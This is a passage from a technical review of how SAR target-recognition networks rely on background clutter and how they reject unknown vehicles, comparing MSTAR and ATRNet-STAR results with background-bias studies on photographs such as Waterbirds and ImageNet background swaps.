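Dong and colleagues start from a diagram of causes. In their account, a network extracts some features from the vehicle and some from the ground, and both affect its answer, although only the vehicle determines the true class. They want to estimate what the answer would be if the vehicle features alone drove it. Causal statistics does this by splitting the data into groups, estimating the answer within each and averaging:

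P(Y | do(X)) = Σᵢ P(Y | X, Fᵢ) · P(Fᵢ)

Y is the class, X is the vehicle features, and Fᵢ is the i-th group. The notation do(X) means setting X deliberately instead of observing it. In the method, the groups are n sets of features that the network computes from the same chip, and each gets an equal weight of 1/n.

A second network, a VGG16, takes the same chip as input and produces a weight for every feature. The method multiplies the features by these weights and classifies the result. The total loss is the ordinary classification loss plus λ times the sum of the n losses from the weighted features. Dong and colleagues got the best results with λ = 0.1.

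Nothing in this procedure identifies the ground. The second network receives no mask or altered background and learns its weights only from the class labels, so it may strengthen the clutter, as the attention module that Li and colleagues examined did. The equal shares also have no effect on training, because the factor 1/n is inside a logarithm and only adds a constant to the loss.

The causal weighting method raised accuracy on MSTAR from 92.8 to 98.6 percent for VGG16 and from 98.4 to 99.2 percent for A-ConvNet. But an improvement on the standard test, where the ground is the same as in training, can't show that a network uses the ground less. Adding a second VGG16 also makes the system larger, so a fair comparison would add an equally large network without the causal weighting.

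One of their extended tests probably includes ground that is new for the T72. They trained on one vehicle each of the BMP2, BRDM2, BTR70 and T72, then tested on five other T72s, four of which probably come from the Florida flights. The BRDM2 is probably the only training vehicle from there, so a network that recognised the site would tend to call these T72s BRDM2s. The method labelled 96.6 percent of the T72 images correctly, but the plain VGG16 already reached 93.0 percent.

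This is some of the better evidence that an ordinary network can recognise a T72 away from its training ground. The contrast with the large losses under pasted clutter may arise because Florida grass looks much like Alabama grass, or because the pasted seams caused part of those losses. The lowest score came from S7, which was probably imaged in Alabama with the training T72. The plain network recognised 79.7 percent of its chips and the corrected one 80.2, so differences between individual T72s seem to have mattered more than the ground for this vehicle.

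### How new the test ground was

The published results come from tests of very different difficulty. The table gives one result for each method and a second for HDANet.

| Method | Ground in the test | Classes | Ordinary network (%) | With the method (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dong and colleagues, VGG16 | Same as in training | 10 | 92.8 | 98.6 |
| Zhang and colleagues | Pasted from other MSTAR vehicles' chips | 10 | 54.4 | 94.4 |
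| Geng and colleagues, ResNet18 | Pasted from MSTAR terrain images | 5 | 55.2 | 97.5 |
| Peng and colleagues, ResNet18 | Pasted from MSTAR terrain images | 10 | 41.7 | 96.0 |
| HDANet, against ECCNet | Other MSTAR fields, not pasted | 3 | 76.9 | 94.8 |
| HDANet, against ConvNeXt | New scenes in ATRNet-STAR | 40 | 16.5 | 33.6 |

HDANet is the only one of these methods with a result on ground from outside MSTAR, reported in Liu and colleagues' benchmark. It scored only three points higher than Shaya's ConvNeXt did with the surroundings blanked out.

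The gap between the last two rows is partly due to the number of classes, but the scenes also differ much more. MSTAR's measured fields are all grass, and the same radar imaged its terrain and vehicles at the same resolution. Pasting can't make up for this, because a clean vehicle next to a picture of a wall lacks the cover and extra echoes of one parked beside a real wall.

Shaya proposes comparing several approaches on a change of scene: dimming the background in steps, pasting vehicles onto other backgrounds and penalising attention outside the box around the vehicle. The comparison would need to use the same network and training recipe for every approach. Methods that rely on exact vehicle outlines would also have to estimate them from the images, as they would in the field. That step failed for Peng and colleagues' cut-out vehicles when the ground changed.

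## Vehicles the classifier was never shown

A network trained with the background removed or changed still chooses only among the vehicles in its training data. A network trained on MSTAR has ten outputs, so it gives one of ten labels to any chip, including one that shows a bus, a shed or a type of tank missing from the training data. The standard test can't reveal this weakness because every test chip shows one of the ten vehicles.

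A confuser is a vehicle that looks like a known target but isn't one. In open-set recognition, the system can label an object "unknown" instead of assigning it to a known class. Most such systems do this when a score for how well the chip fits the known classes is below a rejection threshold. Safaei and colleagues described *Open-Set Automatic Target Recognition* (2022) as the first work on this problem in target recognition. However, radar researchers had been testing whether their programs rejected MSTAR confusers since at least 1998.

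### Scoring a system that can refuse

Suppose a system receives five chips of known vehicles and four of confusers, and scores each from 0 to 1. The known vehicles score 0.99, 0.95, 0.90, 0.80 and 0.60, and the system misidentifies only the one at 0.90. The confusers score 0.92, 0.70, 0.50 and 0.40.

| Threshold | Known vehicles accepted (%) | Known vehicles accepted and named correctly (%) | Confusers accepted (%) |
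|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 80 | 60 | 25 |
| 0.55 | 100 | 80 | 50 |

The columns show the detection rate, the correct classification rate and the false acceptance rate. Lowering the threshold raises all three, so a correct classification rate means little without the false acceptance rate at the same threshold.

The ROC curve, which AdaptSAPS also uses, plots detections against false alarms as the threshold varies. The area under it summarises all thresholds in one number, which equals the chance that a random known vehicle scores higher than a random confuser. In the example, the known vehicle scores higher in 16 of the 20 possible pairs, so the area is 0.80. The area doesn't measure whether the system names the vehicle correctly, or whether anyone could have chosen a good threshold before seeing the confusers.

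### Why softmax confidence is a weak guide

A network converts its raw class scores into probabilities with the softmax function:

p(k) = exp(z(k)) / Σⱼ exp(z(j))

Here z(k) is the raw score for class k, and the sum runs over all classes. Under the simplest rejection rule, a chip is rejected when its highest probability is below a threshold. This relies on unfamiliar objects getting low probabilities, but the survey *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (2025) notes that some images outside every known class still get high confidence.

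Softmax probabilities depend only on the differences between the raw scores, so a classifier can be as confident about an unknown vehicle as about a known one. With three classes, a T72 might get raw scores of 5, 1 and 0, while an unknown truck gets 2, −2 and −3. The truck matches its best class much less well, yet the highest probability is 97.6 percent for both. *A Survey on Open Set Recognition* (2021) notes that developers have to choose the threshold for rejecting unknowns using only the known classes.

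Lee and Kim (2024), in *Adaptive Residual Transformation for Enhanced Feature-Based OOD Detection in SAR Imagery*, showed how much the detection of unknown vehicles depends on which vehicles are unknown. They trained A-ConvNet on five MSTAR classes (2S1, BMP2, BRDM2, BTR60 and BTR70) and tested it on all ten. The highest softmax probability separated known from unknown vehicles well, but the separation was much worse when they swapped the two groups, although the best threshold hardly changed. They found the best threshold using the test chips, including those of unknown vehicles, which a user in the field couldn't do.

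Lee and Kim's method uses label smoothing to make the network less certain. Ordinary training pushes the probability of the correct class towards 1. With their smoothing value of 0.4 and five classes, training aims for a probability of 1 − 0.4 + 0.4/5 = 0.68 for the correct class and 0.08 for each of the others.

### Distances, tails and reconstruction

Other methods use the network's features, the numbers it computes just before the raw scores. Chips of one class form a cluster in these numbers, so a chip far from every cluster probably shows something else. The usual measure is the Mahalanobis distance,

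d(k) = √[ (f − μₖ)ᵀ Σₖ⁻¹ (f − μₖ) ]

where f is the chip's feature vector, μₖ is the average vector of class k and Σₖ is the class's covariance matrix, which records how widely each feature varies and how features vary together. The same difference counts for less in a feature that varies a lot within the class.

*Incremental Learning-Based Open-Set Classification of Unknown UAVs via RF Signal Semantics* (2026) identifies drones from their radio signals. It gives each class its own limit, equal to the mean distance of the class's training examples plus three standard deviations of that distance. For a class with two independent, normally distributed features, the mean distance is 1.25 and the standard deviation is 0.66, so the limit is 3.2. If the features have standard deviations of 1 and 3, the system rejects a chip four units from the centre along the first feature, because its distance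 is 4, but accepts a chip four units away along the second, because its distance is 1.3.

OpenMax, which *OSAD* (2024) credits as the first open-set method for deep networks, adds an "unknown" output to the softmax. It measures how far each class's training chips lie from the class centre, then fits a Weibull distribution to these distances. This distribution comes from the statistics of extreme values, which are useful here because the farthest chips mark the edge of a class better than the average ones do.

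For a new chip, the curve gives the probability that its distance lies beyond the class's edge. OpenMax moves that fraction of the class's raw score to "unknown". If the probability is 0.9 for the T72 in the earlier example, OpenMax moves 4.5 of its raw score of 5 to "unknown" and leaves 0.5. With the other two scores unchanged, softmax then gives "unknown" 94 percent. If the probability were 0.1, the T72 would get 94 percent instead.

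Reconstruction methods train a network, using only known vehicles, to compress each chip into a few numbers and rebuild the image from them. The network should rebuild an unknown vehicle badly, so the system rejects chips with a large reconstruction error.

### Confuser tests on MSTAR

The classic test adds two confusers to Wright Laboratory's three-class test of the BMP2, BTR70 and T72. *Classification and rejection of MSTAR data* (Ramamoorthy and Casasent, 2004) extended it to eight targets and added two new confusers to the standard pair. *MINACE filter classification algorithms for ATR using MSTAR data* (Patnaik and Casasent, 2005) used correlation filters, templates that respond strongly when a chip matches a vehicle seen from a certain range of directions, and chose their settings using confuser and clutter images. *SAR classification and confuser and clutter rejection tests on MSTAR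 ten-class data* (Patnaik and Casasent, 2007) kept such images out of both training and validation, which is closer to real use because developers can't collect examples of every vehicle the system will meet.

*SAR Target Feature Extraction and Recognition Based on Improved Clustering-based Discriminant Analysis* (Hu, Liu and Wu, 2009) compared its method with five earlier ones on this test, training on one vehicle of each type. The system gave each chip the class of its nearest training chip, or rejected it if the distance was too large. All results below are for a detection rate of about 90 percent.

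| Method | Confusers | Known vehicles named correctly (%) | Confusers accepted (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Support vector machine | 2S1 and D7 | 84.9 | 34.3 |
| Support vector machine adapted for rejection | 2S1 and D7 | 85.4 | 45.3 |
| Hu and colleagues | 2S1 and D7 | 88.8 | 18.1 |
| Feature space trajectory (Ramamoorthy and Casasent) | ZIL131 and D7 | 83.0 | 17.0 |
| Improved feature space trajectory | ZIL131 and D7 | 87.7 | 20.8 |
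| MINACE filters (Patnaik and Casasent, 2006) | ZIL131 and D7 | 86.5 | 17.5 |
| Hu and colleagues | ZIL131 and D7 | 88.8 | 8.0 |

The false acceptance rate depends as much on the choice of confuser as on the method. Hu and colleagues' system accepted 28.8 percent of the 2S1 howitzers, 8.8 percent of the ZIL131 trucks and 7.3 percent of the D7 bulldozers. They attribute the howitzer's higher rate to its closer resemblance to the targets. Replacing the howitzer with the truck more than halved the average false acceptance rate, with no change to the system. They also chose the number of clusters based on results, apparently on the test chips, so their reported advantage may be somewhat overstated.

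Rejecting unknown types also makes it harder to recognise new vehicles of a known type. Their system rejected 5.6 percent of the chips of the BTR70, the same vehicle it had trained on. It rejected 10.2 percent of the BMP2 chips and 13.8 percent of the T72 chips, which each included two vehicles it had not trained on. A tighter threshold would reject more howitzers, but also more T72s that differ from the one in the library.

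Later work tests deep networks by holding out some of MSTAR's classes. *Electromagnetic Scattering Kernel Guided Reciprocal Point Learning for SAR Open-Set Recognition* (2024) trained on seven classes and used the BMP2, BTR70 and T72 as unknowns. Methods that classified the known vehicles more accurately also tended to be better at rejecting the unknown ones. *An Entropy-Awareness Meta-Learning Method for SAR Open-Set ATR* (2023) reported precise rejection in the standard condition and when the depression angle or vehicle version changed.

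Flynn, Ebersole and Zelnio (2025), in *The Comparability of Model Fusion to Measured Data in Confuser Rejection*, combined simulated and measured chips from SAMPLE with extra vehicles from MSTAR. They divided the classes into ten mission targets, which the system must name; in-library confusers, which are included in training without their names; and out-of-library confusers, which appear only in the test. They rejected confusers using the length of the feature vector, F = √(Σ f(j)²), which keeps information about match strength that softmax discards.

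During training, a mission target adds (50 − F)² to the loss if F is below 50, and a confuser adds F². A chip with an F of 30 adds 400 if it is a target and 900 if it is a confuser. These penalties push the two groups apart. Another term rewards equal probabilities across all classes for confusers. The table compares one ResNet18 with an average of 25, trained with and without 250 measured chips.

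| Measure | One network, simulated only | One network, 250 measured chips added | 25 networks, simulated only | 25 networks, 250 measured chips added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Area under the ROC curve | 0.823 | 0.912 | 0.797 | 0.952 |
| Accuracy on mission targets, no rejection (%) | 43.2 | 86.2 | 35.2 | 92.2 |
| Accuracy on all chips, with rejection (%) | 41.2 | 71.0 | 31.6 | 74.0 |

Averaging 25 networks helped only when their training data included some measured images. The best system classified 92.2 percent of the mission targets correctly, but its accuracy was 74.0 percent when it also had to reject confusers. Flynn and colleagues attribute much of that gap to confusers that the system misclassified as two particular mission targets. They chose the rejection threshold that maximized the difference between the share of confusers rejected and the share of targets wrongly rejected, which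 requires examples of confusers.

### How the ground can decide a rejection test

A held-out class in MSTAR differs from the known classes in its vehicle and also in its patch of ground. A system could therefore refuse it because the grass is unfamiliar. The same system might accept a confuser on familiar ground and refuse a known tank in a new field. The usual test includes only two of the four possible combinations:

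| Vehicle | Ground | Right answer | Answer from the ground alone | In the usual MSTAR test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known | Familiar | Accept | Accept | Yes |
| Known | New | Accept | Refuse | No |
| Unknown | Familiar | Refuse | Accept | No |
| Unknown | New | Refuse | Refuse | Yes |

No published experiment seems to have filled in the two missing rows by swapping the ground around known and held-out vehicles. The claim that the ground affects rejection is therefore an inference from evidence that networks use the ground to classify vehicles.

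The collection sites make the problem worse. In the classic confuser test, the targets probably all come from the Alabama flights and the confusers from the Florida ones, so a program that only told the two collections apart could accept every target and reject every confuser. The test with seven known classes has almost the same flaw. If its T72s are those of the standard split, all three unknown classes come from Alabama, along with just one of the seven known classes, the BTR60. Rejecting every Alabama chip would then exclude all the unknown vehicles and still accept about 89 percent of the known ones.

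The early results suggest that the classifiers of that time made little use of the difference between the sites, since they accepted between 17 and 45 percent of the confusers. They had no Florida chips in training, so they couldn't have learned that difference. Hu and colleagues also cut each vehicle out of its clutter before classifying it, which they say earlier work had not done, and their false acceptance rates were the lowest in the comparison. If classifiers had rejected confusers mainly because of unfamiliar grass, removing the grass should have made rejection harder. The methods differ in other ways too, so this is only modest evidence, and it concerns classifiers that predate deep networks.

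The ground might explain why Lee and Kim's results changed when they swapped the groups. In their first arrangement, the known classes included three from Alabama and two from Florida, so the ground alone could not identify a single class. After the swap, the T72 was probably the only known class from Alabama, so a network that used the ground would tend to label the unknown BMP2s, BTR60s and BTR70s as T72s with high confidence. The different training vehicles could also be responsible. Repeating the swapped test with one of MSTAR's Florida T72s in training instead would help separate the explanations, because no known class would then come from Alabama.

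Lee and Kim's own method may also depend on the training and test images having similar backgrounds. It standardises each feature vector and subtracts a training chip's vector from the test chip's. The variance of the difference is 2(1 − ρ), where ρ is the correlation between the two vectors, so it is 0.2 for a close match with ρ = 0.9 and 2 for unrelated chips. They expect the subtraction to cancel clutter that both chips share if the scenes are similar. If a known vehicle were imaged in a new field, the clutter would not cancel in this way, and the larger difference could make the vehicle look unknown.

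Reconstruction error has a similar weakness when it is averaged over the whole chip. In an invented example, the vehicle fills 5 percent of the pixels, with an average error of 1 if it is familiar and 4 if it is unknown. The ground fills the other 95 percent, with an average error of 0.5 if it is familiar and 1 if it is new. An unknown vehicle on familiar ground then has an average error of 0.05 × 4 + 0.95 × 0.5 = 0.675, and a known vehicle on new ground has 0.05 × 1 + 0.95 × 1 = 1. Any threshold that rejects the unknown vehicle also rejects the known one. Measuring the error only on the vehicle's pixels would reduce the problem.

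*A Global Model Approach to Robust Few-Shot SAR Automatic Target Recognition* (2023) came close to testing the effect of background. It tested a seven-class MSTAR classifier on held-out MSTAR classes and on simulated vehicles with different backgrounds. More training images per class clearly improved detection of the held-out classes but made little difference for the other kinds of unknown image. However, the simulated images differed in vehicle, background and image source all at once, so the effects of these changes can't be separated. Pasting held-out vehicles onto the ground of known classes would isolate the effect of background, with known vehicles pasted the same way to control for the seams.

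### A known vehicle missing at one angle

A vehicle can also be unfamiliar because the system has no images of it from the current angle. A reference library may cover most vehicles at every depression angle but lack images of a few at some angles. Shaya simulated this gap with the 40 civilian vehicles of ATRNet-STAR. He trained ConvNeXt-Small at two depression angles but left out ten classes at the angle used for testing. Those ten classes had 230 chips each at the other angle, while the remaining 30 had 115 at each angle. He did this for four groups of ten, so that each class was left out at the test angle once, and compared the results with those of his single-angle networks.

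| Training angle of the missing classes → test angle | Missing classes, when no class has the test angle (%) | Missing classes, when 30 others have it (%) | The 30 other classes (%) | Missing-class chips given to one of the 30 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30° → 45° | 71.0 | 68.6 | 85.6 | 26.4 |
| 15° → 45° | 41.0 | 28.7 | 81.1 | 68.7 |
| 15° → 60° | 22.4 | 9.0 | 68.6 | 89.5 |

Adding images of other vehicles made the network worse at recognising the missing classes, although the training chips for those classes had not changed. At the 45-degree gap, accuracy on the missing classes fell from 22.4 to 9.0 percent. Individual runs with the added images ranged from 2.7 to 13.1 percent, depending mostly on which classes were missing.

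Shaya compares the 89.5 percent with the 75 percent that random answers would produce, since 30 of the 40 classes are in the library at that angle. The effect is clearer among the wrong answers alone. Random wrong answers would name one of those 30 classes 77 percent of the time, but the network's did so 84, 96 and 98 percent of the time in the three rows. The bias was present even at the 15-degree gap, where accuracy hardly fell.

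His explanation is that the network learns to associate the look of the test angle with the classes it has seen there. In the training data, every chip at a 60-degree depression angle belongs to one of 30 classes, so the network can use the angle as a shortcut and rule out the other ten without increasing its training error. The background may strengthen this shortcut, because the vehicles shared the same scenes, and a factory wall seen from 60 degrees appears in training only beside those 30 classes. Running the background-only control on this experiment would show whether it does.

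Shaya describes the wrong answers as confident identifications, but he recorded only the class the network chose, not its confidence. A rejection threshold might catch some of these errors, and measuring the area under the ROC curve between the missing and library classes at the test angle would show how many.

He suggests using the depression angle, which a radar system normally knows. The system would calculate the gap between the image's angle and that of the nearest library image of each candidate vehicle, and pass the image to an analyst when the gap is large. This only works if it checks every vehicle that might be present. At the 45-degree gap, the network labelled 89.5 percent of the missing chips as vehicles that have library images at exactly the right angle, so checking only the named vehicle would miss all of those errors. But checking all 40 would send every image taken at 60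 degrees to an analyst, including the 68.6 percent of library-class chips that the network labelled correctly. The system also can't calculate a gap for a vehicle that isn't in the library at any angle.

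## Background reliance in ordinary photographs and what carries over to military images

Li and colleagues found that networks trained on MSTAR use clutter, and they compared these networks to a classifier that told wolves from huskies by the snow in the background. Photographs offer far more varied material than radar chips for studying reliance on background. But a result on photographs applies to military images only if it doesn't depend on something those images lack.

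### The tanks and the weather

The best-known example of shortcut learning is a story about tanks that probably never happened, according to *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend*, an essay that collects tellings from 1992 to 2017. In the usual version, the US Army trained a neural network to find tanks hidden among trees. The network did well on photographs held out from training, then failed on a new batch. Someone noticed that the original photographs with tanks had all been taken on cloudy days and those without tanks on sunny ones.

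Versions of the tank story disagree on almost every detail. In the earliest printed one, which Hubert and Stuart Dreyfus published in 1992, the tanks stood in sunshine and the empty woods under cloud. In others, the clue is the angle of the shadows in the morning and afternoon, or two rolls of film that a laboratory developed differently. In some, the network separates American tanks from Soviet ones, or real tanks from plywood copies. Jeff Kaufman, who searched for the source separately in a discussion of *machine learning and unintended consequences*, also found nothing earlier than 1992.

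The story may have begun with a question from the computer scientist Edward Fredkin. In 2013 he recalled hearing a talk in Los Angeles, about fifty years earlier, on a network that detected tanks. He suggested from the audience that one picture came from a sunny day and the other from a cloudy one, so the network might only be measuring brightness. He didn't claim that anyone had confirmed this.

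The essay links that talk to a project at Philco-Ford, where in 1962 and 1963 Laveen Kanal and colleagues built a small network to recognise tanks in aerial photographs. Kanal later wrote that the method worked well and that the Army classified the final reports, which would explain why nobody corrected the rumour. The group's image processing also removed overall brightness, so its network probably couldn't have made the mistake. This account is a reconstruction, and a lack of sources can't prove that no such failure occurred.

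The essay also argues that a modern network is unlikely to fail in this way. Training usually includes random changes in brightness, most networks start from weights pretrained on the more than one million photographs in ImageNet, and a heat map would expose a network that ignored the tank. Results on MSTAR weaken each of these arguments. Shaya rescaled the brightness of every chip, and his pretrained network still identified most of the vehicles from the ground around them. Heat maps of networks trained on MSTAR have led researchers to opposite conclusions. However, the essay is mainly about systems in use, and MSTAR is a benchmark.

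The snow example is real, but the researchers built in the flaw deliberately. In *Why Should I Trust You?*, Ribeiro and colleagues (2016) trained a classifier on 20 photographs chosen so that every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. They did this to test whether their explanation method, LIME, helps people notice a bad classifier. They showed 27 graduate students ten predictions, including two wrong ones, for a husky on snow and a wolf without it. Before seeing LIME's explanations, 10 students trusted the classifier and 12 mentioned snow as a possible cue. Afterward, 3 trusted it and 25 mentioned snow.

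The experiment tested people's judgement and does not show how often networks learn such a rule from data that nobody has deliberately biased. The students also had an advantage over anyone who inspects a network's errors on MSTAR. Two of their ten photographs departed from the usual pairing of animal and background, whereas MSTAR's standard test never shows a T72 on the patch of grass where a truck was imaged.

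### Photographs from other collections and other places

Unplanned links are common too. In *Unbiased Look at Dataset Bias*, Torralba and Efros (2011) trained a simple classifier to identify which of twelve photograph collections an image came from, using 1,000 training images from each. It was right 39 percent of the time, against 8 percent for guessing. To rule out differences in subject matter, they repeated the test on cars cropped from five collections, and the classifier was right 61 percent of the time, against 20 percent for guessing. One collection showed mostly side views of cars, and another had many racing cars.

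They then trained car classifiers on one collection and tested them on others. They measured average precision, which is 100 when a classifier ranks every image with a car above every image without one. Across six collections, it averaged 53.4 when training and test images came from the same collection and 27.5 when they came from different ones. Of the six, Caltech-101 is the most like MSTAR, because its photographs typically show a single object in the centre. A classifier trained on Caltech-101 scored 96.9 on that collection and averaged 26.7 on the other five. Part of this gap exists because the other five are harder. Classifiers trained on them scored only 28.2 to 68.4 on test images from their own collection.

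Camera traps come closer to MSTAR's arrangement of one vehicle on one patch of ground. They are fixed cameras triggered by heat or motion, so each one records many animals against the same scenery. In *Recognition in Terra Incognita*, Beery, Van Horn and Perona (2018) trained a network to identify 15 kinds of animal in images from ten cameras in the American Southwest, then tested it on images from the same cameras on other days and from nine new cameras.

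| Input | Error at familiar cameras (%) | Error at new cameras (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Whole image | 19.1 | 41.0 |
| Crop around the animal | 8.1 | 19.6 |

Cropping more than halved the errors at both sets of cameras, but the network still made over twice as many errors at new cameras as at familiar ones. Crops still include some of the ground, but the background alone may not explain the increase, because a new camera also changes the lighting and the view of the animal. The overall mix of species was similar at the two sets of cameras, so it probably doesn't explain the increase.

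The vegetation and animals changed with the seasons, so splitting the images at a single date made the test harder. Beery and colleagues therefore trained on even days and tested on odd days. Testing a classifier on the same MSTAR vehicles in another season might likewise have been harder than testing it with a two-degree change in depression angle. Researchers still use the camera-trap images to study changes of place. *WildIng* (2026), for example, evaluates a model on them and on photographs from the Serengeti.

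### Swapping the background

Photographs taken in different places differ in more than their backgrounds. To change only the background, Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues (2020), in *Noise or Signal*, grouped ImageNet photographs into nine broad classes, such as dog, bird and vehicle, then cut out the main object and pasted it onto other backgrounds. Networks they trained only on backgrounds were right 40 to 50 percent of the time, compared with 11 percent for guessing.

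Their most useful control for radar research separates the effect of the background from errors introduced by cutting and pasting. One version of the test pasted each object onto a background from another photograph of the same class, and another used a background from a random class. Both versions contain cutting and pasting errors, so the difference in accuracy between them isolates the effect of the misleading background. The table shows the accuracy of ResNet-50, a common convolutional network, in percent.

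| Background behind the object | Trained on the nine classes | Trained on all of ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 96.3 | 96.2 |
| Pasted, same class | 89.9 | 82.3 |
| Pasted, random class | 75.6 | 76.3 |

Both networks lost about 20 points in total. The misleading background accounts for 14.3 of them in the network trained on nine classes, but only 6.0 in the network trained on all of ImageNet. The ImageNet network lost the other 13.9 when Xiao and colleagues pasted the object onto a new background, even a suitable one. Geng and colleagues' pasting test on MSTAR did not control for this effect of pasting.

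Xiao and colleagues also report that for 87.5 percent of the objects, at least one background made the network name the background's class. That is a worst case, because they searched many backgrounds for one that worked, but a few backgrounds misled the network on many objects. The background from a single insect photograph made the network answer "insect" for up to 52 percent of the other objects.

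Training on images with random backgrounds raised accuracy on such images by 17.3 points but somewhat reduced it on the original photographs. Newer studies still use these images. *Inference Dynamics* (2026) pairs each object on a same-class background with the same object on a random one, keeping its pixels, position and size fixed.

### Worst-group accuracy

When only a few images break the link between object and background, average accuracy can hide a failure on them. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, built a dataset called Waterbirds to study this. They pasted photographs of waterbirds and landbirds onto scenes of water or land, which gives four groups. Most of the birds have a matching background, and only 56 of the 4,795 training images show a waterbird on land. Worst-group accuracy is the lowest accuracy in any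 group:

A(worst) = min over g of (correct answers in group g / images in group g)

An ordinarily trained ResNet-50 scored 97.3 percent on average but 60.0 percent on its worst group, waterbirds on land. This group makes up 1.2 percent of the training images. In a test set with the same mix, getting 40 percent of the group wrong lowers the average by about half a point.

Sagawa and colleagues then tried group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO), which minimises the loss of the worst group instead of the average loss:

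min over θ of [ max over g of L(g, θ) ]

Group DRO, which trains a network to minimize its average loss on the worst group, raised worst-group accuracy to 76.9 percent on Waterbirds but hardly changed it on two other datasets. A large network can fit every training image, including the 56 rare ones in Waterbirds, and the loss is then near zero in every group, which leaves little for the method to reduce. With a strong penalty on large weights, which stops the network from fitting everything, group DRO reached 84.6 percent. Ordinary training with a strong penalty reached only 21.3 percent, because the network fit the common images at the expense of the rare ones.

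Later work has made the test harder. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) changed the mix of species within the rare group, and the worst-group accuracy of most existing methods fell. Pal, Varshney and Rai (2025), in *Shortcut Invariance*, removed both rare groups from training, so that the background predicted the type of bird perfectly. Ordinary training then scored 23.9 percent on the worst group, well below the 50 percent expected from guessing, and their method scored 31.0 percent. With the rare images restored and a pretrained ResNet-50, ordinary training scored 72.6 percent and their method 87.3 percent. Because both the training images and the network changed, it's unclear how much each change helped. ResNet-50 dates from 2015, so these results are weak evidence about the largest current vision models.

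### Where radar images differ

The background of a photograph often has a real connection with the object. Ducks live near water, so a network that has learned to associate the two may benefit from this in a new place. Xiao and colleagues' background-only networks did well on photographs with different backgrounds from those in training. But the clutter in an MSTAR chip is speckled grass, and no kind of grass is typical of a T62. A network can use the grass only through the brightness, texture or layout of a particular patch, which doesn't help elsewhere. The ATRNet-STAR scene test is consistent with this, since the ground gave Shaya's network almost no help in new scenes.

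The same difference may make new ground less harmful in radar images, because an unfamiliar field of grass contains no object that the network has learned to link with another class. That would explain why Dong and colleagues' plain VGG16 succeeded on T72s that probably stood in another state. Brightness seems to matter more, since Peng and colleagues' networks lost much of their accuracy when only the brightness of the clutter changed.

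Centring the vehicle in a chip resembles cropping to the animal in a camera-trap image, and neither stops errors from rising in new places. Beery and colleagues found that the error rate on crops was 2.4 times as high at new cameras. On ATRNet-STAR, Shaya's network that was given only the square around the vehicle went from 5.3 percent errors to 69.2 percent in new scenes, a factor of 13. The two increases aren't directly comparable, because ATRNet-STAR has more classes and its training scenes contain few viewing directions.

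It is easier to tell ten vehicles apart by their backgrounds than a thousand kinds of object. The tank essay argues that training on many classes from many photographers weakens shortcuts that work for only a few classes. Xiao and colleagues found that networks trained on all of ImageNet relied less on backgrounds than those trained on nine classes, but in a preliminary check, neither the finer classes nor the larger number of images explained the difference. Shaya's background-only control showed that having 40 vehicle types didn't prevent the problem in ATRNet-STAR.

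Group DRO relies on rare images that show a class against an unusual background, and MSTAR lacks them. If each of the 14 vehicles in the standard split stood on its own patch of ground, the ten classes and 14 patches would make 140 possible groups, and the dataset would contain only 14 of them. Measuring worst-group accuracy over the other 126 would require pasting vehicles onto other backgrounds or collecting new images. MSTAR is therefore closer to Pal and colleagues' experiment without rare groups than to the original Waterbirds.

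Their remedy may not suit MSTAR, because it assumes that the features most strongly correlated with the label belong to the shortcut and adds the most noise to them. On MSTAR, networks score higher when shown only the vehicle than when shown only the ground, so those features could well belong to the vehicle.

### Which findings researchers have reproduced

| Finding on photographs | Nearest result on radar images | How far it carries over |
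|---|---|---|
| Backgrounds alone predict the class | Shaya's network named 73.3% of MSTAR vehicles from distant ground | Several groups have found this on military vehicles |
| A new background misleads a network that can see the object | Geng and colleagues' ResNet18 fell from 99.8% to 55.2% | Found on military vehicles, but pasting may exaggerate the loss |
| Training on random backgrounds reduces the loss | The same network recovered to 97.5% | Found on military vehicles, with pasted ground only |
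| Errors rise sharply in new places, even on crops | Shaya's vehicle-only network fell from 94.7% to 30.8% on ATRNet-STAR | Found on civilian vehicles; MSTAR's other grass fields give a milder test |
| A program can tell which collection an image comes from | One model confused the two MSTAR classes that shared a site and a file conversion | Suspected |
| Group DRO raises worst-group accuracy | MSTAR has no vehicles on another class's ground | An assumption |

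Infrared images need their own tests because radar experiments can't show how strongly an infrared network would rely on the background. An infrared camera records heat, and the temperature of the ground changes with the time of day and the weather. If a team filmed tanks at noon and trucks at dusk, its data would have the same flaw as the data in the tank story, because a network could tell the vehicles apart by the temperature of the ground.

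### Pretraining on photographs

Pretraining might make a network less likely to rely on background such as grass, because the network starts with filters for edges and shapes. The clearest evidence is that Li and colleagues' ConvNeXt-Tiny relied less on clutter when pretrained. They also cite earlier work in which pretrained filters captured texture and shape better than filters trained only on MSTAR.

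The protection is incomplete, since the pretrained ConvNeXt-Tiny relied on clutter more than any of their other networks. Their networks without pretraining tended to use clutter for the classes in which the vehicle stood out least from the ground. The pretrained networks did this too, but also picked up the texture of the clutter in other classes. A filter that can recognise fur or bark may be just as good at recognising a particular patch of grass. However, the pretrained networks were also larger, so size could explain the difference.

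Shaya's results have the same limitation. His pretrained ConvNeXt-Small did better than his small network trained from scratch, both on whole MSTAR chips and on distant ground alone. Each network's ground-only score was about three-quarters of its whole-chip score, so the larger, pretrained network was better at using both the vehicle and the ground.

A network that classifies images well from the background alone doesn't necessarily depend more on the background. Xiao and colleagues trained five networks on whole photographs of the nine classes. The most accurate network correctly classified 45.7 percent of images from the background alone, compared with 41.5 percent for the least accurate. But when a background from a random class replaced one from the matching class, the most accurate network's accuracy fell by 13.0 points, while the least accurate network's fell by 22.0.

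The same could be true of SARATR-X, which did better than ConvNeXt-Small on ground alone. A stricter comparison would paste the same vehicles onto ground from images of their own class and then of another class, and measure how much accuracy each network loses.

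## Background and context in satellite and aerial object detection

A chip classifier gets an image already centred on a vehicle, while an object detector has to find each object in a whole scene, draw a box around it and name it. Nearly all of the scene is background, which researchers can't crop away beforehand as they do with MSTAR. The surroundings may also be more useful to a detector, because many objects in satellite images are only a few pixels wide.

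### Searching a scene

A detector's box counts as correct if it overlaps the true box closely enough. The usual measure is intersection over union,

IoU = |A ∩ B| / (|A| + |B| − |A ∩ B|)

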